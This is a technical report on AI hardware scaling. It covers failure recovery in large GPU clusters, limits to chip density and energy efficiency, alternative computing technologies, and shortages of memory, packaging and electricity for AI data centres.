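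Other designs accept some extra computation in exchange for fewer restarts. In simulations of a cluster with 600,000 H100s, *SPARe* (2026) found that its mix of redundant work and checkpoints improved training time by 40 to 50 percent over checkpoints alone or full duplication. Reinforcement learning gives operators more ways to handle failures, because generating the model's attempts at a task needs little synchronisation between GPUs. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that restarts took less than 5 percent of total time, compared with 20 percent for ByteDance's system, in tests on 128 GPUs with a fault injected every ten steps.

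These percentages come from clusters with different failure rates, so they don't show which method is best. According to *FailBench* (2026), nobody had previously compared the main methods on the same cluster with the same faults across different ways of dividing up training.

### Wrong results and slow machines

Some faulty GPUs keep running but occasionally return a wrong number, which engineers call silent data corruption. These faults are harder to notice than a GPU that stops. In data parallelism, every copy of the model uses the same sum of gradients, so one wrong gradient spreads the error to the whole cluster in a single step, and the sum doesn't show which GPU caused it.

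*LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption, and that Google estimated it occurred in Gemini training every week or two. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions, 5.5 percent of the total, and engineers traced all of them to seven machines. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

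Ordinary tests miss many of these chips. ByteDance found that NVIDIA's diagnostic tool caught only 70 percent of them. Both companies therefore run a small training job with all randomness removed, which should give exactly the same result on every healthy machine, and look for machines whose results differ. ByteDance still needed 71 minutes on average to resolve a case of invalid numbers, compared with a minute and a half for a typical GPU software error. The known cases may also be an undercount, because an error that makes the model only slightly worse might never be noticed.

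The effects of a slow machine are visible, but the machine itself can be just as hard to find. A single slow GPU can hold back thousands of others. *TrainMover* cites measurements in which background programs and network problems slowed training by 35 percent on average. Such a slowdown doesn't necessarily reduce useful time, because the job is still making progress.

Meta's software finds a slow GPU by measuring how long each GPU spends exchanging data with the others. The slow GPU has the shortest time because it joins each exchange last, after the others have been waiting for it. For jobs that hang, a related method identified the right server in 97.8 percent of about 1,500 failures introduced on purpose.

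### The same fear about supercomputers

Supercomputer designers worried about failures long before AI companies did. *Toward exascale resilience* predicted that on an exascale machine, saving a job's progress and restarting it would take longer than the average time between failures, so the job could never finish. HPCwire's *The Other Exascale Challenge* (2010) reported a forecast that this might happen before 2015. A later paper with the same title as the first, *Toward Exascale Resilience* (2014), still warned of machines that "never stay up long enough to progress in their computations".

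Frontier, the first US exascale machine, failed often. Its programme director said in 2022 that the time between failures was "hours, it's not days", according to insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge* (2022). Atchley (2023), in *Checkpointing Tips*, a set of slides for Frontier's users, assumed a failure every five hours and recommended that a job on the full machine save about once an hour. By Young's formula, those figures imply that each save takes six minutes and that the job loses about 20 percent of its computing time. A job on a fifth of the machine would fail once every 25 hours and lose about 9 percent.

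Despite these losses, Frontier was available for 99.81 percent of its scheduled time in 2024, and jobs used 87 percent of the available hours, according to OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that runs it. More than half of that use came from jobs that each ran on at least a fifth of the machine. The forecasters were roughly right that failures would come several times a day, but saving a job's progress took minutes rather than hours.

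Frontier's record is only partly reassuring for AI training. A supercomputer usually runs many separate jobs, and a broken server stops only the job using it, but a large training run can occupy an entire cluster for months.

### Can recovery keep up with larger clusters?

Epoch AI argues that failures do not limit cluster size in practice. If saving a checkpoint takes 2.5 seconds, a training run the size of Llama 3's would stop making progress only at about 70 million GPUs. Keeping copies in GPU memory would raise that limit to about 560 million. For larger models trained on correspondingly larger clusters, the limit would be in the billions of GPUs or higher.

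These figures compare failures with the time needed to save a checkpoint, but Meta's experience suggests that stalls after a failure become a problem much sooner as clusters grow. At the per-GPU failure rate from Llama 3's training, a cluster of a million GPUs would make no progress if each failure stalled it for three minutes. The 6.5 million H100s that communication limits might allow would have a failure every 28 seconds, so the healthy GPUs would have to resume within about three seconds to lose no more than 10 percent of the time.

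Much of the present stall comes from software. Meta's system waits 60 seconds before it decides that a GPU has failed, and the company already has a faster detector that it plans to connect. If healthy groups hardly had to stop, the main remaining loss would be the group under repair:

lost share = GPUs per group × repair time / GPU-hours per failure

At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster divided into groups of 8,192 GPUs loses 2.7 percent of its computing time if each repair takes ten minutes, however many groups it has. Larger models may need larger groups, and groups ten times the size would raise the loss to 27 percent unless repairs became faster.

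Faster chips would also help, because a cluster would need fewer of them for the same computing power. Rubin GPUs have four times the 16-bit speed of H100s. If each failed no more often than an H100, a Rubin cluster with the computing power of 6.5 million H100s would have a failure about every two minutes instead of every 28 seconds.

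## How much further can chips improve, and what could replace the GPU?

Conventional chips could probably do 100 to 200 times as many operations per joule as they do today before they reach physical limits. Better manufacturing now adds only about 10 percent a year, so much of the near-term growth in speed per chip will come from putting more silicon in each package. Optical links and stacked chips are close to volume production and would reduce the energy needed to move data. Technologies that would replace digital transistors are much further away.

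### Where manufacturing stands in late 2026

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures NVIDIA's GPUs, names each generation of its process after a length that no longer matches any part of a transistor. It makes Rubin on its 3-nanometre process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. The newer 2-nanometre process, N2, reached volume production at the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 accounted for 8 percent of TSMC's revenue from wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, and the 3-nanometre process accounted for 33 percent (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

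The table shows what TSMC promises for N2 and the processes after it. Designers can use each improvement to run chips faster or to save power, but can't get both benefits in full. N2's figures come from TweakTown's *TSMC plans next-gen A14 process node (1.4nm) production for 2028* (2025), A16's from PhoneArena's *TSMC's A16 process node will be ready for mass production* (2026), and A14's from TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC (2026) announced the other two in April.

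| Process | Volume production | Compared with | Speed gain | Or power saving | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Late 2025 | Earlier processes | up to 15% | up to 30% | |
| A16 | 2027 | N2P, an improved N2 | 8 to 10% | 15 to 20% | up to 10% |
| A14 | 2028 | N2 | 10 to 15% | 25 to 30% | nearly 20% |
| N2U | 2028 | N2P | 3 to 4% | 8 to 10% | 2 to 3% |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 | | | about 6% |

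A16 also moves the power wires to the back of the chip. It will be ready in 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* reports that TSMC expects customers to start volume production only in 2027.

Each new manufacturing process once halved the area of a transistor. TSMC's step from N2 to A14 takes about three years and raises density by nearly 20 percent, or about 6 percent a year. The step also reduces power use enough to allow 10 to 13 percent more computation per joule each year, close to the rate that Bill Dally's breakdown implies for manufacturing. A chip moved from the 3-nanometre process to A14 would need roughly half the power at the same speed. TSMC says a process takes five to seven years to develop and bring to volume production, so any process that will reach volume before 2031 is probably already in development.

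Shrinking transistors has also stopped making them cheaper. Constantin cites an estimate that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre process, and that at 3 nanometres it was back at its level of about 2005. A denser process puts more transistors on each wafer, but each wafer costs more to make. If an A14 wafer costs 20 percent more than an N2 wafer, A14 transistors are no cheaper than N2 transistors.

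On-chip memory (SRAM) is another obstacle because it now shrinks more slowly than logic, according to John Hennessy's Stanford University slides. Memory took up 44 percent of Google's TPU v2. If the rest of such a chip shrank to half its area while the memory stayed the same size, the chip would still take up 72 percent of its old area.

### Larger packages instead of larger dies

A lithography machine can print at most 858 square millimetres at once, an area known as a reticle. The H100's die, at 814 square millimetres, nearly fills it. TSMC plans to start using High-NA machines, which print finer lines, in 2030 (张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*). With today's masks, these machines print only half the area at once, so the largest die would be smaller. TSMC aims to introduce larger masks in 2031.

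Designers get around the limit by joining several dies in one package. Smaller dies are also less likely to contain a defect. If a wafer has one defect per ten square centimetres, scattered at random, about 45 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies have none, compared with 67 percent of dies half that size. (Manufacturers save some of the faulty dies by switching off the damaged cores.) But the connections between dies take up area, use energy, and have lower bandwidth and efficiency than wires within a die, according to *Monad* (2023), a paper on designing such packages.

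TSMC already produces packages with an area of 5.5 reticles and plans a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large computing dies, compared with Rubin's two, and twenty stacks of high-bandwidth memory. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, NVIDIA planned a four-die version of Rubin for 2027, and the present two-die version draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts. At the same power per die, a ten-die package would draw about 9 kilowatts, so it would be faster but no more efficient.

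### When will transistors stop shrinking?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, estimates how fast GPUs could become if transistors stopped shrinking near the size of an atom. Epoch AI fitted a formula to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021:

speed ∝ cores^0.92 / (process size)^0.40

Doubling the number of cores raises a GPU's peak 32-bit speed, excluding tensor cores, by 89 percent. Halving the process size with the same number of cores raises it by 32 percent. Smaller transistors therefore help mainly by making room for more cores.

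The model extends both trends until the process size reaches a limit, usually between 0.7 and 3 nanometres. Designers can then still add cores for a few years by using fewer transistors in each. The model also sets a minimum number of transistors per core, based on past GPUs, which had at least 600,000. In 1,000 runs with different limits, transistors typically stopped shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stopped growing around 2033. GPUs reached their final speed between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

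Rubin is already in that range. NVIDIA lists its ordinary 32-bit speed as 130 trillion operations per second, or 1.3 × 10¹⁴. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* also gives 400 trillion for 32-bit matrix multiplication, which the model doesn't cover. Reaching the top of the range would take almost three more doublings, or until around 2034 at the model's pace of one every 2.7 years.

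Actual progress on this measure has been slower. The H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, so Rubin is only 1.9 times as fast with 4.2 times as many transistors. NVIDIA has used most of the extra transistors for other things, above all tensor cores. 16-bit operations matter far more for AI. Rubin performs 4,000 trillion of them per second, but the model gives no limit for them.

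The physical limit is also less certain than the dates suggest, because the model treats the names of processes as transistor sizes. Epoch AI calls process size "a made-up term" but found that it had tracked real dimensions closely. That relationship has since weakened. If the names N2 and A14 (2 and 1.4 nanometres) were real lengths, density would double between them, but TSMC promises an increase of less than 20 percent. At the 3-nanometre generation, neighbouring transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart. The sizes in process names could reach the scale of an atom long before transistors do, but transistors may also shrink much more slowly than the model assumes.

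Heat is one limit on how small transistors can get. When switching a transistor takes only about as much energy as random thermal motion supplies, it turns on and off by itself. Constantin cites a 2015 estimate that this happens at a gate length of 4 to 5 nanometres, though the limit depends on the material. A team at Tsinghua University has made a single transistor with a 0.34-nanometre gate from graphene and molybdenum disulfide, but a chip needs hundreds of billions of transistors.

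### How much energy efficiency is left?

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, ask how many operations per joule conventional chips could ever do. (CMOS is the kind of transistor circuit in almost all processors.) They start from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. A circuit that erases a bit turns two possible states into one, and the lost information has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, which means heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

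No practical chip can get that low. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much energy to hold a bit reliably, and one operation switches many transistors. A simple 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, and perhaps 30 of them switch at a time. Control circuits can multiply that number many times.

Charging and discharging a wire also takes energy, equal to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. At today's capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre, a 240-nanometre wire at 0.7 volts uses about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, roughly 8,000 times Landauer's minimum.

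Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Smaller transistors use less energy, but a wire of a given length has had about the same capacitance since at least 2007, so sending data across the whole chip takes as much energy as before unless the voltage falls. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while sending a 16-bit number across a chip takes 9.6 picojoules, or 64 times as much. Reading the number from memory outside the chip takes about 80 picojoules.

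The researchers gave each factor a range of plausible best values, then repeatedly drew values at random from these ranges and calculated the resulting efficiency. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy, which gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹², so chips could become about 207 times as efficient. This estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation.

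The same comparison for Rubin gives 130 times at 16 bits and 240 times at 4 bits, assuming 1.8 kilowatts. The two figures differ because Rubin is only about nine times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, not 16 times. At 16 bits, Rubin does 1.6 times as many operations per joule as the H100 at full rated power. (The 2.3-fold gain for a whole data centre relied on running the chips at lower power.)

If GPU efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has in the past, the remaining 130-fold gain would take about 19 years. With manufacturing improvements alone, which now add 10 to 13 percent a year, it would take more than 40. Chips are therefore unlikely to reach the energy limit before the 2040s, but progress could slow long before then.

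Much of the possible gain depends on lower voltages. Cutting the supply from 0.7 to 0.2 volts would make wires 12 times as efficient, but transistors switch more slowly at low voltage, so they leak current for longer during each operation. The industry's 2022 roadmap projected a much smaller drop by 2037, to about 0.6 volts, with gates 38 nanometres apart. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing, they would become only about 1.7 times as efficient.

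The estimate is also optimistic because it includes only the wires within the arithmetic circuits and leaves out the energy used to access memory. At 5 picojoules per bit, the figure Ho and colleagues give for ordinary memory, reading 19.2 trillion bytes per second would take 770 watts, more than 40 percent of Rubin's power. Even if everything else used no energy, a chip with Rubin's speed and bandwidth would be only about 2.3 times as efficient as Rubin. A 200-fold gain would therefore also require memory that uses much less energy, or programs that read it much less often.

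### Can computation get cheaper after transistors stop shrinking?

Prices can keep falling for a while, because buyers pay much more than transistors cost to produce. TSMC had a gross margin of 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If competition cut that to 40 percent, its prices would fall by almost half without any technical progress. NVIDIA adds its own margin. Owners could also keep chips longer if new ones were hardly better, and using a chip for six years instead of three halves its cost per year.

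Epoch AI cites a 2020 estimate by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that smaller transistors, specialised chips and a more efficient industry would together cut the price of computation about a millionfold from its level that year before it stopped falling. Epoch AI's own limit of 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar appears to be a mistake. A GPU at the performance limit Epoch AI predicts would do that many operations in three years, so at $10,000 per GPU, a dollar would buy only 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹.

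Electricity limits how far the price of computation can fall. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The GB300 costs about $42,000 and draws about 1.4 kilowatts. The rest of the data centre roughly doubles that power, bringing the electricity bill to about $12,000 over the same period. If the chip were free, computation would cost about 4.4 times less.

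If hardware were free and chips achieved the full remaining gain in energy efficiency, 16-bit computation would be about 800 times cheaper than on a GB300 and roughly 2,000 times cheaper than on the A100 of 2020. That is still far short of Cotra's millionfold figure. To reach it, developers would need shorter number formats, much cheaper electricity or a different kind of chip.

### Does specialisation run out?

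Custom circuits can do more with the same transistors, but how often can designers repeat the gain? Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, separated the two sources of progress. They used data on 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much faster a chip should be because of its transistors alone. Dividing its actual gain by that figure gives the "chip specialization return":

return = total gain / gain from better and more numerous transistors

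Bitcoin-mining chips became 510 times as fast per square millimetre in about four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of only 1.7 for better design. The fastest video-decoding chip was 64 times as fast as the slowest, but the factor from design was below one, so designers were getting less from each transistor than before. In five game tests, GPUs became 4 to 6 times as fast between 2011 and 2017, and the factor from design was between 0.95 and 1.44.

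The first move to specialised hardware can still bring a large gain. Google's first TPU was 80 times as energy-efficient as CPUs at running neural networks. But once a chip does little except the required calculation, designers have few ways left to improve it. SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, calls this problem "computational confinement" and gives Bitcoin as the example, since every miner calculates the same fixed function. Adding parallel units doesn't solve the problem, because they need more transistors and power.

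Fuchs and Wentzlaff then estimated how much improvement remained if 5 nanometres were the last process.

| Task | Chip | Remaining gain in speed | Remaining gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding | Custom | 3 to 130 times | 1.2 to 14 times |
| Graphics | GPU | 1.4 to 2.5 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Image-recognition networks | Reprogrammable | 2.1 to 3.4 times | 2.7 to 3.5 times |
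| Bitcoin mining | Custom | 2 to 20 times | 1.4 to 5 times |

They were wrong about which manufacturing process would be the last, as TSMC now makes 3- and 2-nanometre chips. By Dally's breakdown, AI chips gained roughly 800-fold from specialisation between 2012 and 2024, far more than any of their examples did.

Since 2022, though, NVIDIA's 16-bit speed has followed the pattern the study found. Using transistor count in place of the study's fuller measure, the return on specialisation from the H100 to Rubin is about 0.95 at 16 bits, compared with 2.1 at 8 bits. Gains from specialising chips for AI have therefore slowed where the calculation stays the same. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this in mature fields with stable algorithms, so a major change in how neural networks work could give chip designers new room to specialise.

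### What could relieve the GPU's limits?

The estimate by Ho and colleagues covers only digital chips that use electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose the energy of each switching step as heat. Several candidates below differ in one of these ways.

| Candidate | What it would relieve | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom AI chips | Instruction overhead, NVIDIA's margin | In volume |
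| Wafer-sized chips | Data movement between chips | On sale from Cerebras; TSMC plans a package of similar scale for 2029 |
| Stacked chips | Distance between logic and memory | Two-layer CPUs since 2021; A14 version due in 2029 |
| Optical links | Energy and delay between chips and racks | Production of the newest type starting in 2026 |
| Analogue computing | Moving weights out of memory | Mostly research |
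| Photonic computing | Slow switching, heat | Mostly research |
| Reversible computing | Heat from switching | Research |

Custom AI chips have not improved faster than GPUs. According to figures in Hennessy's slides, Google's TPUs went from 46 trillion 16-bit operations per second in 2017 to 2,300 trillion in the TPU v7 of 2025. They improved by 63 percent a year, almost the same as the 62 percent for NVIDIA's chips. Control circuits took up only 2 percent of the TPU v2, compared with 30 percent of a typical CPU core, so there is little overhead left to remove.

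Some custom chips sacrifice memory capacity for speed. NVIDIA's Groq 3 keeps its data in on-chip memory and reads about 80 trillion bytes per second, four times as fast as a Rubin GPU, according to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*. But it holds only about 500 megabytes. A model with 744 billion 8-bit weights would need about 1,500 Groq 3 chips but only three Rubin GPUs. On-chip memory cells are shrinking so slowly that this gap will be hard to close.

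Wafer-sized chips keep data on short wires. Cerebras uses a whole wafer as one processor instead of cutting it into separate dies. Sending a bit across an ordinary chip takes about 0.6 picojoules, compared with 1 to 10 for sending it to another chip. TSMC's planned 40-reticle system would give other designers a similar amount of silicon in one unit. A large cluster would still need many of these units, so its network would remain a limit.

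Stacking memory directly on top of the processor would bring it even closer and allow shorter, more numerous connections. High-bandwidth memory already consists of stacked chips, but it sits beside the processor. TSMC promises that the 2029 version of its stacking technology, for A14 chips, will have 1.8 times as many connections per unit of area between the two layers as the N2 version.

Heat is the main difficulty. Two layers of logic release twice as much heat under the same surface, and memory is especially sensitive to heat. Constantin describes a vicious circle in which hot memory loses data faster and must be refreshed more often, which produces more heat. The problem would be worse for memory placed on a hot processor. Hennessy also cites the density of connections and the risk of defects as problems.

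Of the newer technologies, optical links are the closest to widespread use. Electrical signals lose more energy the longer the wire, while light loses very little in a fibre. Most clusters already use light between racks, but the parts that convert electrical signals to light sit some distance from the chip. TSMC's new design puts them inside the chip's package. TSMC says this doubles power efficiency and cuts delay tenfold compared with separate modules on the circuit board. The latency wall would move much less, because data still have to pass through switches and each matrix multiplication still takes several microseconds.

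Analogue computing could avoid moving a model's weights at all. In one design, each weight is stored as the conductance of a component called a memristor. A voltage representing the input drives a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in one wire add up, so the memory itself calculates the weighted sum. But electrical noise limits precision, and the chip needs converters to exchange numbers with digital circuits. Laboratories have made memristors about 1 nanometre across, though Constantin considers the technology unproven.

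Photonic computing would calculate with light as well as communicate with it. IBM researchers built an optical switch a thousand times as fast as an ordinary transistor. But photonic components are much larger than transistors, because the channels that guide light must be hundreds of nanometres wide. The H100's transistors are about 100 nanometres apart, so a component 500 nanometres across would take the space of 25 of them.

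Reversible computing aims to recover the energy that ordinary chips turn into heat. A conventional circuit charges a wire quickly and loses half of C × V² in the process, where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Charging through a resistance R over a longer time t loses only about

(R × C / t) × C × V²

The loss falls to a fifth if t is ten times R × C, and to a fiftieth if t is a hundred times R × C. The circuit can later recover the stored energy in the same gradual way. In principle, the method also avoids Landauer's minimum, as long as the circuit never erases information. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because chips would have to be substantially redesigned to use it.

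Slow switching also makes reversible computing uneconomical for now. Electricity makes up about 23 percent of the combined cost of a GB300 and its power over five years. Even a chip that used no electricity would save only that share, and an owner who needed several slower chips to do the same work would spend far more than that on the extra chips. The method would become attractive only if chips got very cheap or electricity very scarce.

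### How long does a new type of chip take to spread?

The GPU took about six years to show its value for AI, from the release of CUDA in 2006 to AlexNet in 2012, and about twenty to become the usual choice for supercomputers. Google's TPU similarly took about a decade from its first chip in 2015 to attract large outside buyers.

These chips had advantages that many candidates lack. Video game sales had already funded GPU development, and both GPUs and TPUs were made in the same factories as other chips. Epoch AI argues that a new technology starts far behind, even if its potential is greater, because the industry has spent so much on refining conventional transistors. Programmers also need new software, and buyers have to trust that it will work.

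Optical links and stacked chips can spread much faster because they work alongside the GPU. A replacement for the transistor would have to be developed for manufacturing and then prove its value for AI. If the first step took the five to seven years that TSMC needs for a new conventional process, and the second took as long as it did for GPUs, the replacement would arrive between about 2037 and 2039. AI companies have far more money to spend on new hardware than they did in 2006, which could shorten this, but a technology that still needs basic research could easily take longer.

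## Can enough chips, memory and electricity be supplied?

By 2030 the industry could probably supply the chips and electricity for a training run about 200 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Memory is the tightest limit on chip production in late 2026, and memory makers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028. Electricity can take longer to arrange than chips, but it costs so much less that builders pay to get around the delays.

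### From wafer to server

An AI chip depends on a handful of companies. TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the arithmetic, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About eight weeks before shipping, TSMC uses a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) to join the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon full of short, dense wires. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Other companies then build the chips into servers and racks.

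In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much of each component went into the 2025 chips of NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon.

| Component | World supply for 2025's chips | Share the four designers used |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% |

Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory, not logic, limited production in 2025. A chip designer who needs more logic wafers can outbid phone and PC makers for them, but getting more high-bandwidth memory or packaging requires new production lines.

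Buyers' behavior is better evidence of a shortage than AI's high share of HBM and CoWoS packaging purchases, because hardly anyone outside AI buys either. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three HBM makers had effectively sold out by May 2026. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the lithography machines inside them.

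Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, by outside estimates, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. As the packaging shortage eased, memory became scarce. Chinese companies had been large buyers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until new US export controls cut them off, but American chip designers soon took up the supply. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, the H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288.

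The four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the total rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025. At that share, a 50 percent rise in the price of HBM would raise the cost of a chip's components by about 30 percent.

A memory shortage doesn't limit computing power in a fixed ratio, because GPUs differ in how much memory they carry relative to their speed. A B300 has 288 gigabytes, or about 128 for each H100's worth of 8-bit speed, which is 60 percent more than the H100 itself. A Rubin GPU with the same 288 gigabytes would have only 33 for each H100's worth. The same quantity of memory would support almost four times as much 8-bit computing power in Rubin GPUs as in B300s, or nearly twice as much at 16 bits. NVIDIA's switch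 to Rubin could therefore raise the computing power it sells even if memory supply hardly grew, as long as memory makers can produce enough of the newer HBM4.

### How long will the memory shortage last?

HBM consists of stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones, so it competes with other DRAM for the same factories. In 2024, memory makers produced much of their extra HBM by converting DRAM capacity. This let AI companies buy more memory but left less for other buyers. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) describes the resulting shortages across several industries. The memory shortage has also raised GPU prices.

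SK Hynix took in $78.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). For comparison, Micron put the HBM market at $35 billion for all of 2025, though SK Hynix also sells other kinds of memory.

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects 2027 to be the worst year of the memory shortage (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). Chen (2026) reports Samsung's forecast in *Samsung*. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, warned that soon "even money can't buy goods" (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

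| Forecaster | Worst period | End of the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 2027 | 2030 or later |
| Samsung | 2027 worse than 2026 | After 2028 |
| Team Group | Until mid-2027 | Late 2028 at the earliest |
| Epoch AI (HBM only) | | After 2027 |

Three of the four forecasters sell memory and benefit from a long shortage. Kwak spoke on the day SK Hynix listed its shares on Nasdaq. Samsung is using the shortage to move 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multiyear contracts.

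A rally in memory shares stalled in July as some investors began to worry that record AI spending would lead to too much capacity rather than too little. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) discusses a possible surplus by that year, and Howell also raises the risk of overcapacity.

Signed contracts are better evidence than either side's predictions. According to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026), long-term agreements already cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. Large buyers evidently expect memory to stay scarce for at least two more years, and their contracts leave less of it for everyone else.

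Samsung and SK Hynix have both raised their investment, but this has not yet ended the memory shortage. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years* that increasingly complex manufacturing limits how fast new capacity can start up. A customer who pays for a production line today gets no extra memory until engineers have built the line and made it work reliably.

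### The largest sites

Finished chips need data centres to run in. A data centre's IT power is the electrical capacity of its computing equipment, while total site power also covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI usually assumes that total site power is 1.2 times IT power for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 times for others.

Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, was the largest AI data center in September 2026, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. By 6 November, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle had overtaken it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 led again by the end of November. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates from the end of that month, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

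| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Few owners publish these figures, so Epoch AI estimates IT power from the number of chips if it can, and otherwise from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. About 80 percent of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the first two sites could easily be in the wrong order.

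According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, a difference explained by more efficient chips. Power has grown slightly faster than in Epoch AI's 2025 study of AI supercomputers, which found that the largest machines' power needs doubled every year and projected that they would reach 9 gigawatts by 2030.

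Sites already under construction would not keep up with the recent trend. The largest, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in mid-2028, when the trend would require about 4,200. A larger site could still be ready by then if construction started soon, because the fastest builders go from empty land to a working data centre in less than two years.

Schedules also slip. In June, Epoch AI projected that Meta's Prometheus would have the computing power of a million H100s by October. Its November estimate was 770,000, hardly more than in May. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 990,000 by mid-November but wasn't among the five largest at the end of the month. The other four sites in the table had reached their projected sizes. (Epoch AI may also have revised its estimates of what some sites contain.)

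The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined IT capacity of 15.7 gigawatts and a total site capacity of 20.4 gigawatts. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. The sites probably use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average.

### Queues for electricity

A builder can finish a data centre well before the local grid can supply it with power. Epoch AI collected typical delays in 2024, and these delays are why so many companies now want their own power plants.

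| What is needed | Typical wait | How a builder can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years | Pay for one on site |
| Large transformer | Up to 2 years | Order before choosing the site |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | About 5 years | Generate on site, off the grid |
| Long transmission line | About 10 years | Build somewhere else |

The five-year wait arises partly because a grid operator has to check whether each new plant would overload its lines. A plant that supplies only the data centre next door can avoid that wait.

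*How AI is powered* (2026), by the campaign group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of proposed gas plants dedicated to data centres. That is almost nine times the total power of all the sites Epoch AI tracks. Many of these plants will probably not be built soon, if ever. The United States added about 25 gigawatts of gas capacity a year between 2000 and 2010, and at that rate 177 gigawatts would take seven years. The group also counts 200 gigawatts of fossil-fuel plants under development for the grid, whose power data centres would share with other customers.

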